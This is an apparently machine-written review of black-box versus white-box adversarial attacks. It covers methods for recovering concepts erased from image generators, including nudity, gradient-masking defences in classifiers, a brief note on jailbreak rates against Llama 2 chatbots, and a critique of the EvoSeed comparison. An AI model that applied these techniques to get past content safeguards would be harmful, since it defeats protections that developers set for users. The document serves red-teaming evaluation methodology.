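# Black-Box and White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Generative Models: What Each Finds and What Each Misses

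## What the two kinds of attack are, and what it means to miss a failure

An adversarial attack on a generative model is a search for inputs that make the model fail. A chatbot fails when it complies with a request its developer meant it to refuse. An image generator fails when it draws something its developer tried to remove, or something other than what the user described. Developers and outside researchers try to find such inputs before other people do, and usually call this red teaming.

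A white-box attack uses the target model's weights (the numbers set during training) or its internal activations. Most white-box attacks compute gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to each part of the input would raise or lower some score. A black-box attack sends inputs to the target and sees only its outputs. Testers often can't choose between the two. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found that outside auditors of proprietary systems had mostly had black-box access, and argued that this was too little. How much this limits an audit depends on which failures each kind of attack misses. Most experiments that allow a direct comparison use text-to-image diffusion models.

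### Inside a text-to-image diffusion model

Most attack papers target Stable Diffusion, an open model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), describes its parts. The model works on compressed versions of images, called latents. An encoder turns an image into a latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into an image. During training, the developers add random noise to the latents of real images, from a trace to enough to obscure the picture, and train a network called the denoiser to predict the noise. The denoiser receives the noisy latent, the number of the noise step and a text embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the caption. A separate network, the text encoder, produces the embedding. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP as its text encoder, which other researchers had already trained to match images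 with captions.

Generation runs the process backwards. The sampler, the program that controls the steps, draws an array of pure random numbers, the starting noise. The denoiser predicts the noise in it, the sampler removes a part, and the two repeat this until a clean latent remains for the decoder. At each step t the denoiser makes one prediction with the prompt's embedding c and one with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

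ε̃ = ε(z, ∅, t) + α · [ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, ∅, t)], with α > 1

Here z is the current latent and ε is the predicted noise. The prompt affects the prediction only through its embedding, c. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, the embedding and the starting noise together determine the picture.

An attacker can search over the words of the prompt, the embedding or the starting noise, and each requires different access. Anyone can type words into a public service, but to insert an embedding that no prompt produced, the attacker has to run the model or have access to the pipeline's internals. Choosing the starting noise requires control of the sampler. So a gradient-free method is not automatically a black-box attack. Some generators also accept an image with the prompt, which the attacker can vary too. Commercial services add filters, using a word list or classifier to reject prompts and an image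 classifier to block finished pictures.

Image generators process prompts differently now than in the first versions of Stable Diffusion, which used only CLIP to encode text. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux combine CLIP with a second encoder, T5, according to *DiTailed* (2026). The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a generator that uses a multimodal language model to process prompts and input images. *Lens* (2026) takes its text features from GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter language model, and has a separate component that rewrites the user's prompt before generation begins. Much of the evidence on attacks comes from the older models that use only CLIP, and an attack that exploits CLIP may not work on newer models.

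### Erased concepts

Many of the comparisons use models that have undergone concept erasure, sometimes called unlearning, which edits a trained generator and is meant to stop it from producing a chosen object, style or kind of content. The usual procedure adjusts the denoiser's weights until prompts that name the concept produce something neutral, while other prompts work as before. Erased models suit these comparisons because a failure is easy to define: the model produces the concept again.

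An erased concept may still appear without any attack. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Exploitable*, took the 200 prompts with the highest nudity scores from a public benchmark and ran them on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A classifier flagged nudity for 50% of the prompts. After erasure by five methods, the figures were 6%, 12%, 26%, 46% and 46%. The last two methods hardly changed the model's behaviour on these prompts, so any attack on those two models started from 46%, not zero. When the erased concept was golf balls, one method left them in 88% of images, compared with 98% before erasure, and another reduced the figure to 0%.

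*TINA* (2026) suggests that erasure is often incomplete because most methods cut the link between the text and the concept but leave the denoiser able to generate it. Erased models generated the concept again when given an empty prompt and a suitably chosen starting noise. No search over words would have found this attack, even with full access to the model.

### What the attacker can see

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the kinds of attack by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to query it. Casper and colleagues define them by what a tester can do. Black-box access lets the tester design inputs and study the outputs, and white-box access also lets the tester read weights and activations, compute gradients and fine-tune the model. The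 second definition suits this report better because a tester doesn't need the training data to compute gradients.

Grey-box access is anything between black-box and white-box, and authors define it differently. For Casper and colleagues it can mean seeing input embeddings, some activations or the probabilities from which a language model picks its next word. NIST's examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Work on diffusion models uses the term more narrowly. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, use it for an attacker who can extract the denoiser's output at every step, while *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models* (2025) lets the attacker query the denoiser directly, on any latent at any step, without seeing its weights. A result for "grey-box attacks" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of access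 the attacker had.

Black-box attacks divide into query attacks and transfer attacks, depending on where the attacker gets guidance. In a query attack, the attacker tries an input on the target, looks at the output and adjusts the input. An image classifier may return confidence scores that the attacker can use, but an image generator returns only a picture, so the attacker needs a separate detector to score it. Some query attacks estimate a gradient from how the score changes between nearly identical inputs, then follow that estimate. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the input on a surrogate model they have access to, often using that model's true gradients, and then tries it on the target. How well this works depends largely on how similar the two models are.

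Many attacks combine black-box and white-box methods. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by whether the attacker could query the target, what the queries returned, and what data the attacker had at the start. The attacks' assumptions varied so much that some claims of superiority failed in a fair comparison. For example, when Suya and colleagues gave an older, supposedly weaker attack the surrogate models that its rival could use, the published ranking no longer held.

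### Why the label "black-box" is in dispute

Authors can disagree widely about a single attack, and Ring-A-Bell is an example. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* The attack searches over words, guided by the distance between the candidate prompt's text-encoder embedding and one that carries the forbidden concept. The search never queries the target model. Hsu and colleagues call the attack black-box and model-agnostic, and say it needs no knowledge of the target except access to the text encoder.

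That exception is a large one. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2024), whose *DiffZOO* attack uses only queries, object that attacks of this type are not strictly black-box, because CLIP is part of the image generator. They add that if the target uses a different encoder, the same method becomes a transfer attack. Zhang and colleagues go further and list Ring-A-Bell among the white-box attacks that use gradient descent, although Hsu and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate prompts without gradients. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) describes Ring-A-Bell as requiring no access to the erased model.

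Part of the disagreement can be resolved by looking at which component the erasure changed. Several popular methods edit the denoiser and leave the text encoder unchanged. An attacker with a public copy of CLIP then has the model's exact text encoder but knows nothing about the edited denoiser, so neither "white-box" nor "black-box" describes the attacker's access well.

Komaei Koma and colleagues face the same difficulty with their own attack, BEAP, in which a language model proposes prompts and revises them based on the images that come back. BEAP also uses a text encoder to find words close to the erased concept. They justify the label "black-box" by saying that they obtained this encoder separately and took nothing from the target. This is a reasonable account of how the attacker interacts with the target, but it makes the label depend on where the encoder came from, and a separately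 obtained encoder could still be identical to the target's own. When judging evidence, it is safer to ask which parts of the target the attacker held, which variable the attack searched and which signal it followed.

### Why more access can find less

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also run the model, and so can try every attack that an outsider could. Casper and colleagues list manual, transfer and gradient-free attacks in a table as possible at every level of access from black-box upwards, and gradient attacks as possible only near the top. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call the black-box threat model "a strict subset" of the white-box one, but they also write that black-box attacks often do better than white-box attacks against certain defences.

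Both statements are true, because the first concerns access and the second concerns particular algorithms. A tester with the weights can run every possible black-box attack as well as every attack that needs the weights, and together these expose at least as many failures as the black-box attacks alone. This assumes that both testers face the same system. Someone who has a generator's weights but not the filters of the service that runs it does not have the whole target. It also assumes that the tester with the weights actually tries the black-box attacks. A tester who runs only one gradient algorithm may find fewer failures than a black-box tester.

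The gradient algorithm can fail because of gradient masking, where the model's gradients do not point towards its failures. In image generators, it can also fail for a more ordinary reason. Computing a gradient for the finished image means working back through every denoising step, which takes so much computation that attack designers use a substitute that takes less. UnlearnDiffAtk, a white-box attack on erased models, adds noise to an image that contains the erased concept and searches for a prompt under which the erased model predicts that noise well. BEAP also searches over words, but it scores the finished image with a detector for the failure itself. If BEAP finds more failures, the reason may be this better signal, which a tester with the weights could also use.

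### Counting misses

An attack can only miss a failure that exists, and in practice we know a failure exists because another attack found it. When both attacks are tested on the same fixed set of n cases, W is the set of cases where the white-box attack succeeds, and B is the set where the black-box attack succeeds. The black-box attack's unique finds are the cases in B but not in W, written B∖W, and the white-box attack's are W∖B. There may also be failures among the cases in neither set, but a tester can only estimate how many.

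A test case has to be a goal, such as "make this model draw this concept, starting from this prompt", rather than a particular input. Otherwise, an attack that changes the starting noise and one that changes the words of the prompt would have no test cases in common.

Papers seldom report the two sets. They report the attack success rate, which is |W|/n or |B|/n, and the rates fix only the difference between the two counts of unique finds:

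|B∖W| − |W∖B| = |B| − |W|

Success rates don't show whether two attacks find the same failures. If two attacks each succeed on 50 out of 100 prompts, they may have succeeded on the same 50, which would make one of them redundant. Or they may have succeeded on different prompts, in which case each missed every failure the other found, and a tester who ran both would find all 100.

Unequal rates are more informative. Komaei Koma and colleagues report that, averaged over the five erased models, BEAP succeeded in 97.8% of cases and UnlearnDiffAtk in 56.2%. If each pairing of a prompt with a model counts as a case, BEAP succeeded where UnlearnDiffAtk failed in at least 41.6% of cases, and the reverse happened in at most 2.2%. In the same experiment, Ring-A-Bell did worse than no attack on the model erased with a method called MACE. The original prompts produced nudity 12% of the time, and Ring-A-Bell's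 prompts did so 2% of the time. At least 10% of the prompts therefore produced nudity in their original form but not after Ring-A-Bell rewrote them.

It is unclear how much we can infer about access from BEAP's 41.6 points. BEAP could generate up to 100 images per prompt and averaged about 32, and Komaei Koma and colleagues say that UnlearnDiffAtk's optimization steps are not directly comparable with BEAP's rounds. A useful control would generate the same hundred images from unsteered paraphrases, but none of the five conditions in their comparison does this.

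*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much repeated tries can raise an attack's success rate. It re-examines a study of the chatbot Llama 2 in which a gradient attack scored 31% and a method that only varied the model's sampling settings scored 89%. The gradient attack got one response per request, while the other method got 392 and counted as successful if the most promising one succeeded. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, chance of working at least once in 392 tries. In their own experiment on a smaller Llama 2 model, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests 50 times each at a high-randomness setting. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests, a higher rate than some published attacks had achieved on that model.

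Repeated tries also magnify the errors of the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt has succeeded. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless image in twenty, and its errors are independent, a search over 100 harmless images will almost certainly yield a "success". In a comparison of attacks, that false alarm appears as a failure that only one attack found. As a precaution, Komaei Koma and colleagues scored their results with a detector that had not guided the search. Even a detector like this can favour one attack, because its error rate may differ between the kinds of image or text that the two attacks produce. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's outputs, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

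Chance alone can also produce unique finds. If a randomized attack has an even chance of success on each of 100 cases and is run twice, on average it will succeed on 25 cases only in the first run and on 25 others only in the second. The white-box attack therefore needs a second run before B∖W can be treated as evidence that black-box search finds failures that gradients cannot. The second run shows how many of the cases in B∖W the white-box attack would have found by trying again.

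## Image classifiers whose gradients misled their testers

The idea that black-box attacks can find what gradient attacks miss comes from work on image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. The attacker changes each pixel by at most a small amount, ε, and tries to make the classifier give the wrong label while the picture looks the same to a person. Testers report the share of altered pictures that the classifier labels incorrectly (its error rate) or correctly (its accuracy). Gradient and black-box attacks are easy to compare because all attacks must stay within ε of the same original images.

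### Adversarial training that weakened the attack

White-box attacks on classifiers usually try to raise the loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that should raise the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

This single-step attack takes so little computation that developers can run it throughout training. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues used a close variant for adversarial training of Inception v3, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The trained model resisted single-step attacks but not multi-step attacks, which take several smaller steps. Multi-step attacks seldom transferred between models, so Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the model should also resist attackers who lacked its weights.

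Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that this was wrong. The adversarially trained model mislabelled 22.0% of unaltered images and 26.6% of images attacked with its own gradients. When they computed the same attack on a different, undefended model and transferred the images, the error rate was 36.3%. A second adversarially trained classifier also made more errors on transferred images (31.0%) than on images attacked with its own gradients (21.4%). The ordinary Inception v3, as expected, made fewer errors on transferred images (43.8%) than on images attacked with its own gradients (69.6%). Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had found a hint of the reversal in 2014, when a classifier of handwritten digits made slightly more errors on transferred images.

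Adversarial training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss on attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues explained that this loss can fall either because the model learns to label strong attacks correctly or because the attack becomes weak. A single-step attack relies on the loss changing almost linearly between the original image and the altered one. When they plotted the trained model's loss, they found sharp curvature close to the images, so the slope at an image poorly predicted the loss at distance ε.

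Tramèr and colleagues found that a single-step attack on the ordinary Inception v3 reached on average 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached. On the adversarially trained version, it reached only 7%. The adversarially trained model's gradient was larger on average (0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary model), so the problem was its direction. They then took a small random step before computing the gradient, keeping the total change within ε. This raised the adversarially trained model's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, while the best of their transfer attacks reached 40.8%. The transfer attack had exposed the problem, but this white-box attack, which still used only one gradient, found many more failures.

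### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose that the input x is a single number between −1 and 1 and that the tester starts at x = 0. Let the classifier's margin, its score for the right label minus its score for the best wrong one, be

m(x) = 1 − 2x + 0.3 sin(20x)

The classifier fails where the margin m is below zero. The margin falls steadily to the right, apart from a small ripple. At x = 0 the ripple dominates the slope, which is −2 + 6 = +4, so an attacker following the gradient to lower the margin moves left. One full step to x = −1 raises the margin to 2.73, further from failure than at the start. Many small steps to the left get stuck near x = −0.06, where the margin is 0.84. The classifier does fail to the right, at x = 1, where the margin is −0.73.

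An attacker who can only query the classifier can estimate the slope from two nearby values:

m′(x) ≈ [m(x + h) − m(x − h)] / (2h)

With h = 0.25, the estimate at x = 0 is (0.212 − 1.788) / 0.5 = −3.15. Neither query was a failure, but the estimate points to the right, and a full step that way produces a failure. With h = 0.0001, the estimate is +4, which points the wrong way, as the true gradient does. The first attack worked because h was larger, not because the attacker lacked access to the weights. A white-box attacker could do the same by first moving x by 0.1 in either direction. The gradient there is −4.5, and a further step of 0.9 to the right ends in a failure.

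A gradient can also be exactly zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this in undefended classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one filled bubble, the network's raw scores were 49.2 for "mark" and −48.6 for "blank". These scores give "blank" a probability of about 10⁻⁴³, which 32-bit arithmetic turned into zero. The gradient of the usual loss contains the factor (predicted probabilities − correct probabilities), here [1, 0] − [1, 0], so the whole gradient was zero. In one network, this happened at the first step of the attack for all 1,000 images tested.

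Another of the ballot classifiers kept 50% accuracy even when the attacker could set every pixel to any value. When the attack used the difference between the raw scores instead of the usual loss, accuracy fell to 0%, even with the limit on pixel changes cut to an eighth. Query access alone would not have solved this problem, because an attacker who sees probabilities of exactly 1 and 0 both before and after a small change h also estimates the gradient as zero.

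### Estimating gradients from queries

Query attacks that estimate gradients, as in the one-dimensional example, are known as zeroth-order attacks. For an image, *ZOO* (2017) applies the two-sided formula to one pixel value at a time:

ĝᵢ = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / (2h)

Here f is the attacker's score, and eᵢ is an array with a 1 at position i and zeros elsewhere. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so one full estimate takes 536,406 queries. ZOO reduces the number of queries by updating 128 values at a time and searching over a coarser grid of changes. On an undefended Inception v3, it succeeded on 88.9% of images, compared with 100% for the white-box attack it was modelled on, and it changed the images about three times as much. Its h was 0.0001, which is meant to approximate the true gradient closely, so when the gradient is useful, an attack like this can at best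 do as well as one that uses the gradient directly.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used a method called SPSA in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. SPSA moves all pixels at once, each up or down by δ at random, compares the score with that of the opposite pattern, and averages the result over several patterns. Each pattern requires two queries, however many pixels there are. Uesato and colleagues point out that a true gradient describes an infinitesimally small region, while SPSA measures the effect of a finite change, like using h = 0.25 instead of h = 0.0001 in the example above. Their gradient-free attacks reduced the accuracy of several published defences to nearly zero.

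### Seven of nine defences

In the same month, February 2018, Athalye and colleagues published their study of nine defences accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed that they withstood white-box attacks. Athalye and colleagues found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that follows necessarily from the defence's design, and they described three types. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

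**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative. One defence replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels, 0.66 became 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves this code the same. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around this by running the real defence to compute the output but substituting a similar, smooth function to compute the gradient. Combined with adversarial training, the pixel-encoding defence kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack and 67% under a transfer attack, but BPDA reduced its accuracy to 30%.

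**Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next because the defence is random. One defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. It kept 32.8% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation, and accuracy fell to 0%.

**Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs a network many times, using each output as the next input. The gradient through such a chain can shrink to nothing or grow out of control. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, for example, use a generative model to replace the incoming image with a similar one that the model considers more natural. The general remedy is to search over a different variable, z, from which a differentiable function produces images that the defence leaves unchanged. Athalye and colleagues instead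 broke PixelDefend with BPDA, computing the gradient as if the clean-up step did nothing. Against Defense-GAN, the change of variable produced images that would have beaten a perfect version of the defence, but the real, imperfect one did not reproduce them. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time.

They also list signs that a defence is masking gradients: black-box attacks beat white-box ones, single-step attacks beat multi-step ones, random sampling finds failures where gradient search finds none, and an attack with no limit on ε still fails on some images. The first sign means that the white-box algorithm has failed to use its access, since anyone who has the weights can also run the black-box attack. The algorithm then needs repair before its accuracy figure can be believed. Researchers still use this comparison. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024)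 reports that black-box attacks did better against two defences than AutoAttack, a standard set of mostly gradient-based attacks, and concludes that both defences mask gradients. The absence of this sign does not show that a defence is sound, because when both kinds of attack fail, the model may be robust or both attacks may be weak.

### A differentiable front end that resisted gradient attacks

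Most of the 2018 defences had an obvious likely cause of gradient masking, such as a rounding or random step. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) found strong masking in a model without one. They put a small, fully differentiable denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. The network has a skip connection, a direct path from input to output that normally helps gradients to pass. They froze the classifier and adversarially trained the denoising network for at most one pass through the data, at a very low learning rate.

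On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the front end left accuracy on unaltered images at 91%. Under PGD, a standard attack that takes many small gradient steps, accuracy was 0% without the front end and 88% with it. APGD and FAB-T, two stronger gradient attacks, together reduced accuracy with the front end to 75%, although the paper that introduced FAB had described it as resistant to gradient masking. Boytsov and colleagues then tried two black-box attacks: Square, which makes random changes to square patches, and a version of PGD that uses finite differences instead of gradients. They also ran PGD with a BPDA gradient that skips the front end. They repeated the tests on a system that picked one of three classifiers at random for each query.

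| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18 classifier) | No attack | PGD | Square | Finite-difference PGD | PGD skipping the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 91% | 0% | 1% | 3% | – |
| One classifier with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Random choice of three | 92% | 2% | 76% | 66% | – |
| Random choice of three with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

The front end had almost no effect on black-box attacks against a single classifier. The Square attack reduced accuracy to 1% with or without it. The front end did change the gradient, so a tester who relied on PGD would have missed nearly every failure.

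Boytsov and colleagues give three reasons for diagnosing gradient masking. First, accuracy fell unusually slowly as they raised ε, and it stayed above zero even when the attacker could change every pixel completely. Second, black-box attacks lowered accuracy more than gradient attacks did. On classifiers with ordinary adversarial training, gradient attacks were stronger, as is usual; on one of them, normal PGD left 42% accuracy and finite-difference PGD left 53%. Third, skipping the front end brought accuracy close to zero. They also checked the gradients for numerical faults like the one in the ballot classifiers and found no infinite values or general shrinkage. This narrows down the cause but does not explain how such brief training produced the effect.

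The third row of the table shows the reverse. With three ordinary classifiers and no front end, PGD found nearly all the failures, and the black-box attacks missed most of them. Boytsov and colleagues attribute PGD's success to the classifiers' shared architecture, which let a single altered image fool all three. The black-box attacks probably did poorly because the score changed whenever the system switched classifiers, so it was hard to tell whether a change to the image had helped. The effect depended on the data. On ImageNet, Square still reduced the accuracy of a random choice of three ordinary ResNet-18 classifiers to 2%, but only to 48% when they had front ends.

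Deterministic defences can also disrupt query attacks. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes one that distorts the gradient information an attacker can infer from queries, and reports that it lowered the success of all four attacks tested. A defence can therefore distort a zeroth-order attack's gradient estimates too, and a tester who runs only that attack will overestimate the model's robustness.

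### Repairing the gradient attack

These cases show that black-box attacks can find failures that a particular gradient attack misses, but they give much less reason to think that no gradient attack could find them. Uesato and colleagues reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%, and Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 9% with their repaired gradient, under essentially the same limit on pixel changes. In the front-end study, the repaired attack did better than the black-box ones. The gap was widest for a larger classifier on ImageNet. With the front end in place, accuracy was 21% under Square, 62% under finite-difference PGD, and 0% under PGD that skipped the front end.

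A more recent defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, combines predictions from several layers of a network and from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) measured 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, then lowered it without needing a new technique or a black-box search. Running PGD for 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54.0%. Computing the attack on a copy of the model that averaged the predictions, instead of using the defence's own rule for combining them, reduced the real model's accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the random noise reduced it to 27.5%, and more steps and a different loss reduced it to 11.3%.

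Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues also tested the attack itself. In this test, the tester retrains the classifier's last layer so that every image is certain to have a failure nearby, then runs the attack. The original evaluation's attack found the planted failure only 60% of the time, so it was too weak, regardless of how good the defence was. The first version of their replacement attack had a bug, found by one of the defence's designers, that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit.

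The repairs are persuasive, but most of them depended on knowing which component to bypass, and the Defense-GAN repair was only partly successful. Other methods are more general. *MUTEN* (2021), for example, runs ordinary gradient attacks on a group of altered copies of the model, in which the masking can disappear. Even so, a tester needs some reason to suspect the first result, and a black-box attack that does better is an easy way to get one. For classifiers, black-box search has mainly helped detect bad gradient attacks, and a good gradient attack has usually found at least as much.

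### When the target generates images

An ordinary image generator has all three features that obfuscated gradients in the 2018 defences, although its developers didn't add them for protection. Prompts consist of separate words, so an attacker cannot change one word gradually into another. The starting noise is random, so a gradient computed for one draw may not help with another, although a tester who controls the sampler can fix the noise or average over several draws. The sampler also runs the denoiser repeatedly on its own output, as PixelDefend and Defense-GAN did with their networks. Gradients through the full process therefore take a lot of computation and could vanish or explode. The classifier results don't show how often this happens in generators, so it would have to be tested on generators directly.

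The repairs also carry over less easily to generative models. BPDA could ignore the denoising front end because that network returned almost the same image it received. A sampler turns random noise into a picture, so an attack can't ignore it in the same way. Attack designers need another substitute, such as the noise-prediction error that UnlearnDiffAtk uses on erased models. A search that minimizes this error can miss failures even when its gradients are accurate, because the error doesn't directly measure whether the picture contains the erased concept.

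Comparisons between black-box and white-box attacks are also harder to interpret for generators. In most of the classifier experiments, both attacks changed the same pixels, up to the same limit, and both tried to change the score of the correct label. Attacks on generators often differ in both what they change and what signal they optimize, so masked gradients are only one possible explanation when a black-box attack finds more than a white-box one.

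Testers of generators also can't use a check that works for classifiers. An attacker with no limit on ε can always fool a classifier, if only by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so an attack that fails with no limit must be faulty. An attack that fails to bring back a concept erased from a generator might not be faulty, because there might be no input that brings the concept back. A tester could adapt the test with planted failures by training a copy of the generator to draw the erased concept in response to a known, unusual input, then checking whether the attack finds that input.

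## Evolving the starting noise of an image generator compared with following gradients

An image generator can also be used to attack a classifier. The attacker generates pictures of, say, a cat until one is recognizable to a person as a cat but the classifier misclassifies it, rather than altering an existing photograph. Researchers call such pictures natural adversarial examples. In *Breaking Free*, Kotyan, Mao and colleagues (2024) made them with EvoSeed, a gradient-free method that changes only the generator's starting noise. They compared it with SD-NAE, a white-box attack that follows gradients, and concluded that EvoSeed was better.

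### How EvoSeed searches

Let G be the generator, z its starting noise and c the class of object that the prompt names. Let F_c be the probability that the classifier assigns to that class. EvoSeed draws z at random and then looks for a change η to the noise that solves

minimize F_c(G(z + η, c)), subject to |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

The values of z typically have a standard deviation of 1, and the bound ε was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 in the experiments that measured success rates. The search is a meaningful test only because of this bound. One of the classifiers mislabelled about 4% of the generator's ordinary pictures, so a hundred fresh draws would almost certainly include an error without any search. Some of the same researchers had found earlier that failures occur throughout the noise space, but that most of them are pictures unrelated to the prompt.

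The search algorithm is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It keeps a normal distribution over possible noise arrays, with a mean m, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C that describes which values should vary together. Each generation has four steps:

1. Draw a population of candidates from the distribution, m + σ·N(0, C), and clip every value to within ε of the original noise.
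2. Generate a picture from each candidate and pass it to the classifier. If the classifier gives a wrong label, stop.
3. Otherwise, record the probability of the right label as the candidate's fitness, where lower is better.
4. Move m to a weighted average of the better candidates, stretch C along the directions in which they lay, and adjust σ.

EvoSeed runs for at most 100 generations, each with 4 + 3 log n candidates, where n is the number of noise values. The small generator in the comparison with SD-NAE makes 128 × 128 pixel pictures from 1,024 noise values. With the natural logarithm, which is standard for CMA-ES, this means 24 candidates per generation and at most 2,400 classifier queries, each on a newly generated picture. For 36,864 noise values, the maximum is about 3,500 queries.

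The covariance matrix that CMA-ES has to learn for 1,024 values has 524,800 distinct entries, and 2,400 scores are too few to estimate them well, so CMA-ES probably makes most of its progress by moving the mean. The starting step size of 1 is also much larger than the bound of ε = 0.1, so clipping puts about 92% of the values in the first candidates at the edge of the permitted range.

### SD-NAE, the white-box rival

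Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SD-NAE*, keep the starting noise fixed and change the prompt's representation instead. The text encoder first gives each token (a word or part of a word) its own token embedding, and then combines these into the text embedding. SD-NAE alters the embedding of one token, the one that names the object. It minimizes

L(F(G(z; E(ê))), y) + λ · R(ê, e)

Here e is the original token embedding, ê is the altered one, and E is the text encoder, which receives the other tokens unchanged. L falls as the classifier's prediction moves towards a wrong label y. R measures how far ê has moved from e, and λ sets the weight of R.

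To get the gradient, the attacker works back from the classifier through every denoising step and the text encoder, so the attack needs the weights of both the classifier and the image generator. Lin and colleagues used 20 denoising steps and 20 gradient steps. Even for such small pictures, one attempt took about a minute and 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. Of 200 attempts on the classifier ResNet-50, 43.5% succeeded. Lin and colleagues checked the pictures by eye and counted an attempt as a success only if the picture still showed the right object.

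They also tried the same kind of optimization on other variables. It succeeded in 20% of attempts on the whole text embedding and in only 10% on the starting noise. They suggest the noise figure is low because the long chain of denoising steps impedes the gradient on its way back to the noise. EvoSeed searches the starting noise, the variable on which gradients had done worst.

### The comparison on 300 images

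Kotyan and colleagues ran both attacks with the same small generator against two classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14, and report these attack success rates:

| Attack and setting | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| SD-NAE, λ = 0 | 36.20% | 22.90% |
| SD-NAE, λ = 0.1 | 38.00% | 25.33% |
| SD-NAE, λ = 0.2 | 42.00% | 27.33% |
| SD-NAE, λ = 0.3 | 42.00% | 28.00% |
| EvoSeed, ε = 0.1 | 35.50% | 30.59% |
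| EvoSeed, ε = 0.2 | 50.00% | 46.33% |
| EvoSeed, ε = 0.3 | 63.67% | 54.67% |

The EvoSeed paper calls its method superior "regardless of the hyperparameters", but its own results contradict this. On ResNet-50, EvoSeed with its tightest bound did worse than all four SD-NAE settings. On ViT-L/14 it beat all four, but it led the best of them by only 2.6 points. With 300 images per setting, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. EvoSeed's 8-point lead on ResNet-50 at ε = 0.2 is borderline. It is clearly ahead on both classifiers only at ε = 0.3.

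Four of the fourteen rates, EvoSeed's two at ε = 0.1 and SD-NAE's two at λ = 0, can't come from exactly 300 images. For example, 35.5% of 300 is 106.5 images. The closest comparisons may therefore rest on different sets of images.

Another odd result is that SD-NAE succeeded more often as the penalty λ increased, and most often at the largest value tried. The penalty is meant to keep the embedding near its original value, which should, if anything, make the classifier harder to fool. The experiment may therefore not show SD-NAE's best performance.

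Even the clear lead at ε = 0.3 is weak evidence about the value of gradients. EvoSeed could change every value of the noise up to a fixed limit, ε, while SD-NAE could change only one token embedding, with a penalty weighted by λ but no fixed limit. EvoSeed's success rises with ε, but no setting of λ corresponds to a setting of ε, so we can't tell which of SD-NAE's results would make a fair comparison. EvoSeed could also try up to 2,400 pictures per case, compared with about 20 for SD-NAE at Lin and colleagues' settings.

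A random search would show how much those extra tries contributed, but Kotyan and colleagues ran one only with other generators, which make tiny pictures in ten classes. It made random changes within the same bound, without learning from earlier tries. At ε = 0.1, it succeeded in 40% to 57% of cases, depending on the generator and classifier, while EvoSeed succeeded in 68% to 86%. Random tries alone therefore found roughly half to three quarters as many failures. The comparison is imperfect because the random search spread its changes evenly over the permitted range, whereas EvoSeed's first candidates lay mostly at the edge and so moved about 1.7 times as far.

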